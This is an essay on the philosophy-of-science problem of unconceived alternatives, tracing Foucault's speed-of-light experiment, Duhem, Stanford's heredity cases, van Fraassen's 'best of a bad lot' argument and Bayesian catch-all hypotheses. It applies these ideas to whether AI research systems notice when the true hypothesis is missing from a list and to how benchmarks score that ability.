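# Unconceived alternatives: whether AI systems notice that the true hypothesis is missing from the list

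## The problem of a missing rival hypothesis

In the philosophy of science, the problem of unconceived alternatives is that scientists often test the theories they have thought of and keep the one that survives, but the true theory may not be among them. For example, in April 1850 the physicist Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Physicists had expected this measurement to decide between the particle and wave theories of light. Half a century later, the physicist Pierre Duhem objected that it could not prove either theory, because light might be something that neither described. An AI system that does research by choosing among hypotheses faces the same problem.

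### Foucault's measurement

On the particle theory, which Newton had developed, luminous bodies throw out tiny projectiles. On the wave theory, light is a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that physicists supposed to fill all space. Both theories explained refraction, the bending of a ray as it enters water, but they needed opposite changes of speed to do it. Call the ray's angle in air *i* and its angle in water *r*, counting both from the perpendicular to the surface. For water the ratio sin *i* / sin *r* is always about 1.33. In Newton's theory the water attracts the particles as they reach the surface. This pull speeds up the part of their motion that points into the water and leaves the part along the surface alone, so v(air) × sin *i* = v(water) × sin *r*, and therefore

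sin *i* / sin *r* = v(water) / v(air).

Light should then move about a third faster in water. In the wave theory, the fraction on the right is inverted, so light should move about a quarter slower (Samueli, 2009, *Foucault et la mesure de la vitesse de la lumière*).

In 1838 François Arago, a leading member of the Académie des sciences in Paris, saw that comparing the speed of light in air and in water would decide between the wave and particle theories. Foucault made the comparison by sending sunlight to a small mirror that a steam turbine spun several hundred times a second. The light travelled to a fixed mirror and back, and because the spinning mirror had turned slightly in the meantime, the returning image was shifted to one side by a distance proportional to the travel time. One beam went through air and another through a three-metre tube of water, which tinted its image green. Foucault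 calculated that at 500 turns a second the air image would shift by 0.375 mm and the water image, if light was slower in water, by 0.469 mm. In every arrangement he tried, the water image shifted further. In his 1853 doctoral thesis, *Sur les vitesses relatives de la lumière dans l'air et dans l'eau*, Foucault declared the particle system incompatible with the facts.

Arago had promised more than that, writing that light is a body if the image fell on one side and a wave if it fell on the other. Morizot (2023), in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, points out that Foucault worded his conclusion much more carefully, rejecting one system without claiming to have proved the other.

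### Duhem's objection

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, raised two difficulties. One concerns what the measurement refuted. The prediction that light speeds up in water follows from the idea that light consists of projectiles only when that idea is combined with Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts them, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is wrong. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle optics that agreed with Foucault if they had wanted to. Historical evidence supports him. Isaac Barrow, who taught Newton at Cambridge, had already described light as a stream of projectiles that move more slowly in dense media. In his account, the side of a beam that enters the water first slows down first, which turns the beam towards the perpendicular. Morizot examines four conceptions of light from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries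 and finds, for each of them, at least two authors who drew opposite conclusions about light's speed in water.

The other difficulty underlies the problem of unconceived alternatives. Suppose that everything else in both systems were certain, so that the measurement really did refute the particle hypothesis. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. Duhem denied that two hypotheses in physics are ever the only possibilities, since "the physicist is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". He could point to a third hypothesis that nobody was considering in 1850. James Clerk Maxwell had since shown that light could be a periodic electrical disturbance.

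Light fitted neither theory as its defenders had stated it. The measurement favoured the right side in the sense that Maxwell's light is still a wave, but the wave theory of 1850 described a mechanical vibration of a material ether, which physicists later gave up. Particles also returned to the theory of light. Samueli says the question of whether light is a wave or particles was answered in about 1925, when the work of Niels Bohr and Louis de Broglie on wave-particle duality showed that both old theories were at least partly right.

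On Morizot's account, the many conceptions of light had shrunk to two. Newton's theory had displaced the other particle theories early in the eighteenth century. The wave theories that remained credible differed in many ways, but all of them predicted that light travels slower in water than in air. Once the debate had two sides, physicists counted any argument against one as an argument for the other. This history produced the two options that Arago offered in 1838, which seemed to physicists at the time to be the only ones.

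Some philosophers dispute Duhem's conclusion. Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, argues that it depends on allowing only deductive reasoning in experimental science, and that some principle of inductive inference could give sufficient reason to prefer one hypothesis in a group. Cassini (2015) also defends crucial experiments but distinguishes them from decisive ones, arguing that a crucial experiment can confirm one theory and count against its rivals without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. Both seem right that an experiment can favor one hypothesis over its rivals. Duhem allowed something similar, since he thought the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot showed good sense in abandoning the particle theory after 1850, though logic did not force him to. But a reason to prefer one hypothesis in a group does not guarantee that the group includes the true one.

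### Eliminative inference

The reasoning that Duhem criticised is an example of *eliminative inference*, which means accepting one hypothesis because the evidence has ruled out all its considered rivals. The *rival set* is the set of hypotheses that somebody offers or considers as competing explanations of the same evidence. Doctors and mechanics use eliminative inference every day, usually with success. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, reports the philosopher Kyle Stanford's condition for relying on it: we must be reasonably certain that we have considered all the most likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives. Stanford argues from the historical record that scientists have often failed to meet this condition. It is also vague, as Konstantinou complains, because nobody has said exactly how plausible an alternative must be before leaving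 it out undermines the inference.

A *missing hypothesis* is the true or adequate explanation when it is not in the rival set. It may be missing simply because a tester removed it. An *unconceived alternative* is a missing hypothesis that nobody involved has thought of, as Maxwell's theory was in 1850.

Experiments differ in whether they can reveal that a hypothesis is missing. In a *discriminating experiment*, the listed hypotheses predict different results, as the particle and wave theories did for the speed of light in water. An *exposing experiment* can give a result that none of the listed hypotheses predicts. Foucault's experiment was both, because he could in principle have found that light travels at the same speed in air and water, which neither theory predicted. But Maxwell's theory, like the wave theory, predicts that light is slower in water, so this measurement could not have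 revealed that Maxwell's theory was missing.

### Three abilities

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next action. When the true hypothesis is missing from the list, we can ask such a system to do three things: raise a *flag* (a statement that no hypothesis in the rival set fits the evidence), propose an exposing experiment, and supply the missing hypothesis.

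A small example shows how flagging a missing hypothesis differs from supplying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses a correlation between the time children spend on violent video games and their aggression in the playground. Suppose a tester gives a system two explanations, that playing the games makes children aggressive and that aggression makes children play them, and describes two imaginary trials. In one, a school takes the games away from some children, and in the other, training makes some children calmer.

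| | Aggression once the games are gone | Playing time once the children are calmer |
|---|---|---|
| Playing causes aggression | falls | stays the same |
| Aggression causes playing | stays the same | falls |
| Result of the trials | stays the same | stays the same |

Both explanations fail. A system can flag this by comparing the bottom row with the two above it, without any idea of what the real cause might be. To supply the missing hypothesis, it has to think of something outside the table, such as bullying or parental neglect, that makes children both play more and fight more. A system could do the comparison perfectly and still not think of such a cause.

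The trials also show what an exposing experiment adds. If the school had only taken the games away, unchanged aggression would have ruled out the idea that playing causes aggression, and eliminative inference would have led to the other explanation, which is also false. Together, the two trials can give a result that neither explanation predicts. A system can see this before anyone runs them, again without mentioning bullying.

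Flagging also has limits. Duhem's point about whole packages of assumptions applies here too. If the children went to play at a friend's house, the first trial did not test what it was meant to test, and playing may cause aggression after all. The flag would then be a *false alarm*, a flag raised when the rival set contains the true hypothesis. The opposite problem is that a false hypothesis may fit everything known so far. In 1850 the wave theory passed Foucault's test. A physicist who said, based on that test, that no listed theory fitted would have been wrong about the fit, though right that the true theory was missing.

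### Three degrees of absence

Hypotheses can also be missing to different degrees, and the history of optics has examples of each. Some are known but left off the list. Barrow had published his slow-moving projectiles in 1669, and Thomas Young still cited him in 1801 in support of the view that light is slower in water, yet Arago's either-or had no place for them. (Barrow's theory was false as well, but it was a published rival that would have survived the measurement.)

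Other hypotheses are on no list, but a person could build them from existing ideas. Morizot mentions that one could, at least in theory, combine the idea of projectiles with Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path. Both ideas were available in the seventeenth century. Building such hypotheses is not always easy. In 1927 Alexander Wood tried to rescue Newton's particle theory of light by supposing that friction along the surface of the water slows the particles down. A. I. Sabra later showed that this gives a constant ratio of cosines, whereas the law of refraction requires a constant ratio of sines.

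Other hypotheses need a new concept. Recombining Newton's light particles with the ether waves of 1850 could not have produced the wave-particle duality of the 1920s, because the concepts of particle and wave themselves had to change. The borders between these degrees are not sharp. Maxwell, for example, worked with known electrical laws but added a new quantity, the displacement current, so one could argue about where his theory belongs.

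The easiest test is to delete the right answer from a list of known hypotheses and see how the system responds. Success is weak evidence about hypotheses that need a new concept, because a language model trained on textbooks can rely on memory. If a tester deletes Maxwell's theory from a list of theories of light, the model can supply it, which no physicist in 1850 could have done. The model can also notice that the remembered answer is missing without comparing any prediction with any result, but it can't remember a hypothesis that nobody has conceived. Failure is more informative, because if a system overlooks the absence of a textbook answer, there is little reason to expect it to notice the absence of one that nobody has written down.

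### Tests that always contain the answer

If a research agent accepts the last hypothesis left on an incomplete list, it may design its next experiments on the assumption that this hypothesis is true, and those experiments may never test the assumption. People who rely on such an agent therefore need to know whether it notices when a list is incomplete, and many ordinary tests don't measure this. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. If every task includes the right answer among its options, a system that always picks the best-fitting option loses no points for failing to check whether the list is complete.

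Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let two systems pick the right hypothesis equally often from a complete list, with probability *a*. System A never flags. System B flags a fraction *d* of the incomplete lists, and also raises false alarms on a fraction *f* of the complete ones, independently of whether it would have picked correctly. If a share *m* of the tasks has the true hypothesis missing, and a flag is the right response there, the expected scores are

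A: (1 − *m*) × *a*

B: (1 − *m*) × *a* × (1 − *f*) + *m* × *d*

With *a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.83 when half the lists are incomplete. When every list is complete, *m* is zero and *d* drops out of the formula. A then scores 0.80 and B scores 0.76, so the benchmark ranks the system that cannot notice a missing hypothesis above the one that usually does.

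## Why the true theory may be missing: the arguments of Stanford and van Fraassen

Duhem pointed out that a list of hypotheses is never certain to be complete, but such lists could still usually be good enough. Stanford uses the history of science to argue that in some fields they are not, and that scientists today are probably overlooking serious alternatives too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes a related argument, which needs no history, about what anyone can conclude from finding that one explanation is better than the others on a list.

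### Stanford's argument

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, calls the problem the most substantial threat to *scientific realism*. Realists believe that our best theories are approximately true, including their claims about things that nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Stanford developed the case against them in a book of the same year, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. A critical paper, *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction*, breaks his argument into four steps:

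1. In some field, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without having thought of a relevant alternative.
2. So scientists in that field are probably not good at thinking of all the relevant alternatives.
3. Eliminative inference is reliable only for people who can think of all the relevant alternatives.
4. So scientists' eliminative inferences in that field are probably unreliable.

Stanford exempts everyday uses of eliminative inference from his argument, which covers fields where scientists have a record of overlooking alternatives, mostly those that study what is very small, very distant or long past. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, note that this remoteness comes in degrees. An amoeba is less remote from us than a quark, so we have less reason to worry about our theories of amoebas.

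Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, restricts his claim to overlooked alternatives that were scientifically serious and that the evidence of the time already supported reasonably well. He does so because overlooking other alternatives may do no harm. If nobody in 1800 had thought of a certain theory, but the evidence available then already counted heavily against it, scientists' reasoning would have been no worse for the omission.

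Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence supports several theories about equally. In Stanford's cases it was temporary, because later evidence could separate the theories, but it recurred with each new theory in the field. Novick and Scholl add that the scientists did not know other theories fitted the evidence, because they had thought of only one that did. In chemistry, Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced Georg Stahl's theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Doctors explained disease by an imbalance of bodily fluids, then by bad air, then by contagion and finally by germs. Stanford lists several more successions like these, but he studied heredity in much greater detail.

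### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin published a hypothesis about heredity that he called *pangenesis*. He proposed that every cell throws off tiny particles, or gemmules, which circulate through the body and multiply by dividing. They gather in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring, where they direct growth. The hypothesis explained why children resemble their parents, as well as several stranger things that Darwin thought a theory of heredity had to cover. Offspring could inherit changes that a parent acquired during life, because the gemmules of the changed body part circulated too. An animal could regrow a lost limb, because gemmules collected where the limb had been. A grandparent's features could reappear, because gemmules could lie dormant for generations.

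Darwin called pangenesis provisional in print but was confident of it in private. He wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn it would one day reappear, "begotten by some other father".

According to pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's body. A father's nose sheds gemmules, which build the child's nose. Darwin did not consider that the two noses might instead have a common cause. Father and child might carry the same hereditary material, from which each nose grows separately, as two photographs can look alike because they were printed from one negative. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that such a theory could have explained as much as pangenesis did. This is somewhat disputable, because Darwin accepted reports that acquired changes are inherited, and shared material explains these less easily.

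Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits. If gemmules travelled in the blood, the recipients' offspring should have shown traits of the donors' breed, but they didn't. In the 1870s he worked out his own theory. He called the whole collection of hereditary germs in a newly fertilised egg the *stirp*, a definition reproduced in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*. A few of these germs develop into the body and the rest remain latent. People pass on ancestral peculiarities that they don't show themselves. Galton reasoned that everything they received from their ancestors must have been in their stirp, so the stirp must have held more germs than their bodies used.

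On this theory, the child's stirp comes from the parents' stirps and hardly at all from their bodies. Galton had found the common cause that Darwin missed. According to Novick and Scholl, Darwin did not see Galton's theory as a serious competitor even when Galton presented it to him. Darwin therefore left out an alternative that was no longer unconceived.

But Galton's theory also had no place for hereditary material that both helps to build the body and is inherited. He thought the latent germs could pass to the next generation, while those that developed into the body, with rare exceptions, could not. In modern genetics, the same gene can help to build the body and also pass, as a copy, into an egg or sperm.

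The German biologist August Weismann distinguished more sharply between the reproductive cells and the rest of the body. His theory, developed in the 1880s and 1890s, held that an embryo's cells share out the hereditary units as they divide, until each body cell has only the units it needs. Only the line of cells leading to eggs and sperm keeps the full set. He correctly predicted that reproductive cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material, although Édouard van Beneden had already observed a division of this kind. But Weismann's explanation of why cells differ left out the possibility that turned out to be true, that a muscle cell and a nerve cell carry nearly the same genes and use different ones.

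Three theories from one field are a small sample for a conclusion about science in general. But the cases do show that a scientist who gets one alternative right can still miss the next. Galton corrected Darwin's mistake and Weismann made a correct prediction, yet both worked with an incomplete list of alternatives.

### Scientists rather than theories

Philosophers had already used the history of science against realism, in an argument called the *pessimistic induction*. Scientists once believed many theories that they later judged false, so the theories they believe today are probably false too. A realist can answer that today's best theories are much better than past ones because they make more precise predictions about more things, so the failure of a past theory such as phlogiston is little evidence against them.

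This answer has less force against Stanford, because he generalises about scientists rather than theories. Today's theories may be far better than Darwin's theory of heredity, but it is hard to believe that today's biologists are so much more imaginative than Darwin that they no longer overlook alternative theories.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, agrees that Stanford's argument is new but thinks it changes nothing in the debate about realism. A realist who can explain why parts of our theories will survive, even though earlier theories turned out false, can give the same explanation in response to the worry about unconceived alternatives. He may be right about that debate, but Stanford's argument is more useful for checking a particular inference. Stanford identifies a step that a person can examine and try to improve, namely listing the rival hypotheses, whereas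 the pessimistic induction gives a reason to doubt the conclusion without showing where the mistake lies.

### Which alternatives matter

Konstantinou found Stanford's condition vague. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* similarly criticizes the word "relevant" in Stanford's argument and considers three definitions of it.

Under one definition, an alternative is relevant if it has a real chance of being true, whatever anyone thinks of it. Suppose I find a track in my garden and conclude from its shape that a dog made it. This reasoning is reliable if there are no wolves in the region. But if wolves have moved into the city without my knowing, it is unreliable, even if a dog did make this track.

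The paper argues that this definition leaves Stanford with almost no evidence. As far as we know, phlogiston never existed, so failing to think of it was not a relevant omission. Only the current theory in each field would count as an alternative that earlier scientists missed, and it is trivial that nobody had thought of that theory before somebody did.

This point has force even if my garden isn't typical of science, but the paper counts theories, while Stanford counts scientists. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each chose a theory of heredity from a list that didn't include today's. Although only one theory was missing, three people failed to think of it on three occasions when they could have, which is still evidence about how well people draw up such lists.

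The other two definitions count a theory as relevant if it is plausible, either to today's scientists or to those of the time. Today's scientists would find most abandoned theories implausible, which again shrinks the list of omissions. A historian who relies on past scientists' judgement has to guess what they would have thought of an idea they had never considered. Darwin's response to Galton suggests that they might have dismissed it.

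Anyone who checks a set of rival hypotheses faces the same difficulty. They must use what they already know about the subject to decide which omissions would matter, and that knowledge may be incomplete in the same way as the list, so they may not notice what is missing.

### The parts of a theory that survive

Chakravartty grants that scientists, including today's, regularly fail to think of good alternatives. He defends a *selective realism*, on which we can believe some parts of a theory even though a better theory will probably replace the whole.

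Stanford had raised two objections to this kind of defence. If realists give up too much of a theory to save the rest, they win a *pyrrhic victory*, in which they lose more than they gain. And unless they can pick out the trustworthy parts in advance, they are only using hindsight to call whatever survived trustworthy.

Chakravartty answers both by proposing that we trust claims about properties that experimenters can manipulate systematically. J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different ideas of what an electron was, but all of them believed that it had negative charge. They had good reason to, because experiments used this charge to control electrons. Similarly, physicists gave up the ether in Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light but kept the theory's equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much passes through. Experimenters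 could already control the directions and intensities of light that these equations relate, but nobody could manipulate the ether, so a physicist of the time could have used the criterion without hindsight.

The criterion seems useful, but it leaves out much of what scientists want to know. Choosing between waves and particles was supposed to settle what light is, and a physicist in 1850 could have been confident in Fresnel's equations without knowing whether the true answer was on the list. Chakravartty thinks his position and Stanford's may lead to the same attitude in many cases. He also observes that the heredity theories do badly by this standard, since Darwin, Galton and Weismann could not manipulate the particles they described, and that no sophisticated realist would have been firmly committed to them.

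### Showing that a cause exists

Explaining many facts was not enough to make other biologists accept pangenesis. Novick and Scholl quote the critic George Henry Lewes, who praised it as a way of grouping facts but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in the theory, starting with the existence of gemmules. Both wanted evidence for gemmules that was independent of the facts gemmules had been invented to explain.

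Novick and Scholl call this standard the *vera causa* ideal, from the Latin for "true cause". It requires a scientist to show that the proposed cause exists, that it can produce effects of the right kind, and that it produced the effect in question. Explanatory success may help to show the third, but the first two need other evidence.

They argue that genetics made progress by meeting this standard more and more closely. In 1916 Calvin Bridges published evidence that chromosomes carry hereditary traits. In his fruit flies, a mother's two X chromosomes sometimes failed to separate, so some eggs received both and others received none. An egg without an X could not pass on the mother's version of the traits associated with that chromosome. If it then received an X from the father, the fly showed his version. Eggs that kept both of the mother's X chromosomes and received none from the father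 produced flies with her version. These eggs had the same parentage as the normal ones and differed only in where their X came from. Bridges could therefore rule out the possibility that the cell as a whole was responsible, which other experiments had left open.

Working out what genes are made of took longer. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues took an extract, mostly DNA, from a type of bacterium that has an outer capsule. The extract made a type without a capsule grow one and pass it on to its descendants. Most researchers expected genes to be made of protein, and some suspected that a trace of protein in the extract was responsible. The extract stopped working when treated with an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein. It still worked when further purification brought the protein below 0.02%. At a meeting in 1954 a sceptic named Cooper suggested that the DNA might merely protect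 a tiny amount of active protein, which would break down once the DNA was gone.

Cooper had thought of an alternative that the experiments did not rule out, and there could have been others. Novick and Scholl reply that the range of possibilities had become much narrower. A hidden cause would have to accompany DNA through every step of the purification, and biologists knew how to look for one. One biologist proposed using a radioactive tracer to detect the remaining protein. Even if DNA worked through some mechanism nobody had imagined, the DNA extract would still have transformed the bacteria.

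This answers Stanford better than an appeal to explanatory power, at least where scientists can isolate a cause and change it. The pattern of overlooked alternatives in nineteenth-century heredity remains, but biologists were less willing than Darwin to trust a list. The method helps less with events that nobody can repeat or interfere with, such as the origin of life, and Stanford's worry is greatest for remote subjects like these.

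### Whether modern science searches better

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber offer a different reason for confidence. Even if individual scientists today are no more imaginative than Darwin, the scientific community is much larger and exchanges ideas quickly, so it may find alternatives that no single member would.

Stanford replies that a better search isn't enough, because scientists would have to find nearly all the serious alternatives to be safe from the problem. He also argues that three changes in the organisation of science have made the search worse.

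Before the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers did not earn their living from research, so they could pursue ideas their colleagues thought foolish. Once science became a profession, a researcher's income depended on colleagues' opinions. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through grants, for which scientists must describe a project and persuade a panel of their peers. A researcher now has to convince people trained in the current theory before starting work that might overturn it. As large projects became more common, many young scientists came to work in groups whose direction a senior scientist sets.

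Stanford supports this history with evidence about funding and review. In one experiment, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments more highly than equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD first led their own grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of the competitive research awards in 1980 but fewer than 17% in 2003. In a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at a cancer centre in Texas, 31.4% said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis when their own data did not support it.

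He also questions whether faster communication helps. In idealised models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists who share more information agree sooner but are more likely to agree on a wrong theory, because they drop the alternatives too early.

This evidence makes it plausible that researchers have become more cautious about what they propose. But it doesn't measure how many serious alternatives they fail to think of, so it cannot show that they miss more than their predecessors did. A much larger community may still produce more unusual ideas, even if each member has less freedom. Stanford's own examples also suggest that freedom from professional pressure allows new ideas but doesn't guarantee them. Darwin had great freedom as a gentleman amateur, yet he missed the common-cause theory. Gregor Mendel was a monk when he did the work that later became the foundation of genetics.

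Stanford argues in *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference* that whether conservatism is a problem depends partly on one's view of current theories. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, takes up Stanford's suggestion that realists have little reason to look for radically different theories, since a radical alternative is probably wrong if the current theory is probably right. But realists still have a reason to want somebody to look, because a long search that finds no good alternative is one of the few things that can justify trust in a list of hypotheses.

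### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's argument, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), concerns *inference to the best explanation*. Someone reasoning this way compares the available explanations of some facts, using standards such as simplicity and explanatory power, and concludes that the best one is true. Eliminative inference also works by comparing the members of a rival set.

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, quotes the central passage, in which van Fraassen argues that we can compare only the theories somebody has proposed, so "our selection may be the best of a bad lot". To believe a theory is at least to think it more likely to be true than false. Comparison shows that a theory is better than its actual rivals, but to believe it we need a further reason to think it is likely to be true.

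Shaffer reconstructs the argument with a stronger premise, that the truth is always more likely to be outside the list than on it. The supposed reason is that infinitely many hypotheses could explain any set of facts, while people consider only a few. The premise does not follow, because the number of omitted hypotheses does not determine their combined probability. A doctor's list of five illnesses can contain the right one nine times out of ten, although anyone could invent endless other explanations of the symptoms. Van Fraassen's point in the quoted passage, that a ranking leaves open whether the truth was among the hypotheses ranked, does not need the stronger premise.

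One could argue that people naturally tend to think of true hypotheses, so their lists usually contain the truth. Van Fraassen saw little reason to believe that people have this tendency. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, adds that even if lists usually did contain the truth, this would help with a particular list only if we had reason to think that list was typical.

Shaffer himself replies that van Fraassen confuses two standards of rationality. An ideally rational person would know every possible theory that explains the facts. Real people know only the theories that somebody has formulated, so it would be unfair to call them irrational for failing to compare theories they have never heard of. They can accept the best theory they have and change their minds if a better one appears.

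But accepting a theory provisionally is different from believing it, as Davey points out. It makes sense to work on the best theory available, test it and build on it, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. Van Fraassen asked whether a theory's being the best on the list is a reason to believe it.

### What makes a list good enough

Several philosophers have tried to repair inference to the best explanation by adding a condition. Davey tests the simpler proposals with an example in which he wakes to find the kitchen of his shared flat in a mess. He is already annoyed with one flatmate and immediately decides that this flatmate made it. It does not occur to him that the other flatmate could have done it, though on calm reflection he would find that just as likely.

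Peter Lipton proposes that the best explanation must also be reasonably plausible in itself. This excludes lists on which every explanation is far-fetched. It doesn't help in the kitchen example, because people do make messes, so the accusation is plausible. Requiring the best explanation to be much better than any rival doesn't help either, since no rival has come to mind. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses also fails, because an angry person could think of seven explanations before the obvious one. The right threshold for plausibility is also hard to set. If it is so high that any hypothesis above it already deserves belief, comparing hypotheses adds nothing. Lipton's condition is still worth checking, because a reasoner who finds only implausible candidates has reason to suspect that something is missing.

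Jonah Schupbach argues that van Fraassen mistakes a fault in the list of explanations for a fault in the rule for choosing the best one. A valid deduction from false premises can lead to a false conclusion, and nobody takes this as an objection to deduction. This defence of the rule seems fair, but anyone deciding whether to believe the conclusion still has to find out whether the list was any good. On this view, "the list contains the truth" is a separate premise that needs its own evidence.

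Davey reports that Dellsén thinks a person can be justified in believing an explanation is the best available without being justified in believing it is true. Dellsén's example is Fresnel's theory, which physicists already considered a better explanation of light than Newton's in 1819. Many prominent physicists still remained suspicious of it for most of the 1820s, and in the 1830s the Scottish physicist David Brewster objected that it did not explain how particular substances absorb light. These physicists had noticed that the best theory on the list left some facts unexplained. A careful reasoner should therefore compare the leading hypothesis with the evidence as well as with its rivals. A false hypothesis can still pass this check, as the wave theory did in Foucault's experiment.

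Davey's solution is to require, before the inference begins, a justified belief that the hypothesis is the best of all the *easily available* explanations. These include explanations the reasoner has not thought of but could find with a little calm thought, a textbook or a question to an expert. The angry flatmate fails this requirement because he has not made the effort. Davey calls his situation an *easy bad lot*. To avoid one, a reasoner has to show that somebody has searched seriously for the known alternatives.

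A *hard bad lot* can remain after such a search. Davey imagines an explorer who wants to know whether Bigfoot lives in a certain forest whose wildlife is poorly known. The explorer searches by day and night and in different seasons, leaves hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot. But people keep discovering surprising plants and animals in the forest. It might also contain creatures that can flee faster than any known animal, which would make a Bigfoot that avoids people much less far-fetched. The explorer has considered everything anyone could reasonably suggest and still knows too little to be confident.

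Davey therefore adds a second requirement. The reasoner must be justified in believing that the hypothesis would *remain* the best if scientists were free to keep investigating, even if they thought of new alternatives. He argues that no bad lot can arise if both requirements are met.

A reasoner can meet the second requirement with what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a *severe test*, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Such a test can exclude alternatives that nobody has listed. Detectives who know that a killer was under six feet tall can rule out every taller person without knowing who they are. Jean Perrin used similar reasoning to study Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Any cause outside the liquid should make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. Perrin found no coordination, so he could exclude external causes as a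 group. The result did not exclude unlisted causes inside the liquid, so a reasoner who uses this method has to ask which kinds of alternative remain.

A theory can pass difficult tests and still be replaced by a better one. Davey's example is Newton's law of gravitation, which people could justifiably expect to last. It had led astronomers to the unknown planet Neptune, and it seemed very unlikely that a rival would do as well, but Einstein's general relativity later did better. Davey replies that Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits is still correct, because general relativity gives nearly the same results under ordinary conditions. This defends the law as a description of how planets move, but gives less support to the belief that a force pulls them towards the sun, since general relativity explains their motion by the curvature of space and time.

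Davey's second requirement also implies that a belief can become easier to justify when further evidence becomes impossible to get. Suppose an asteroid destroys the forest. No new evidence about it can now appear, so the explorer can be more confident that "there was no Bigfoot" will remain the best explanation. Davey accepts this consequence, but it is hard to agree with, because the explorer has learned nothing from the asteroid about what used to live there. A ranking that stays the same because nobody can investigate is poor evidence that the list was complete.

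Davey himself raises a further objection, which he leaves open. Suppose a reasoner has enough evidence to be confident that no future rival will beat a hypothesis. That evidence, such as the result of a severe test, may already be a good reason to believe the hypothesis directly. The reasoner would then not need to compare it with the other explanations on the list.

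## What probability calculations show when the true hypothesis is left out

Van Fraassen argued that ranking the explanations on a list does not show whether the list includes the true one. An example with a coin shows that this holds even when the explanations are ranked by exact probabilities.

### Two hypotheses about a coin

Someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 18 heads. Call the coin's probability of landing heads its *bias*, and suppose that the rival set has only two members, a bias of 0.5 and a bias of 0.6. *Bayesian* statisticians compare such hypotheses using three quantities. The *prior* is a hypothesis's probability before the data come in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes's rule connects them:

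posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over the whole list)

If the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, the rule gives these results:

| Bias | Prior | Likelihood of 18 heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00018 | 0.00009 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.00309 | 0.00154 | 94% |

A coin with a bias of 0.6 gives 18 or more heads only about 0.4% of the time, yet someone who read only the last column would be fairly sure that the bias is 0.6.

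The posteriors don't show this poor fit because dividing by the sum makes them add up to one, even if every hypothesis on the list is false. If both hypotheses had made the result a thousand times less probable, the factor of a thousand would have cancelled out and the posteriors would be the same. They only compare the listed hypotheses with each other. If a tester asks an AI system to divide 100% among those hypotheses, the system therefore can't indicate in its answer that the true one may be missing.

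### Adding a catch-all

One remedy is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that some hypothesis outside the listed ones is true. In this example it has a prior of 0.1, and the other two have 0.45 each. The catch-all also needs a likelihood, which we can calculate by treating all biases between 0 and 1 as equally likely within it. Every number of heads from 0 to 20 then has a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. After 18 heads, the catch-all has a posterior of about 76%, a bias of 0.6 has 22%, and a bias of 0.5 has just over 1%. The 0.6 hypothesis is still 17 times as probable as the 0.5 hypothesis, as it was before, but neither is now likely to be true.

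This result depends on what we assume about the biases inside the catch-all. In the next table, we change only that assumption and keep the same data and prior of 0.1.

| Assumption within the catch-all | Likelihood of 18 heads | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| The bias is 0.9 | 0.285 | 95% |
| All biases are equally likely | 0.048 | 76% |
| All biases below 0.5 are equally likely | 0.00001 | 0.07% |
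| The coin has two heads or two tails | 0 | 0% |

With a coin, one can at least defend the second row, because the unlisted hypotheses differ only in one number. Scientists usually have no such defence. In 1850, nobody could have said how probable Foucault's result was if light was neither Newton's particles nor waves in the ether, because the calculation would have required averaging over theories that nobody had thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept that we cannot say anything about how probable the evidence is under a catch-all hypothesis.

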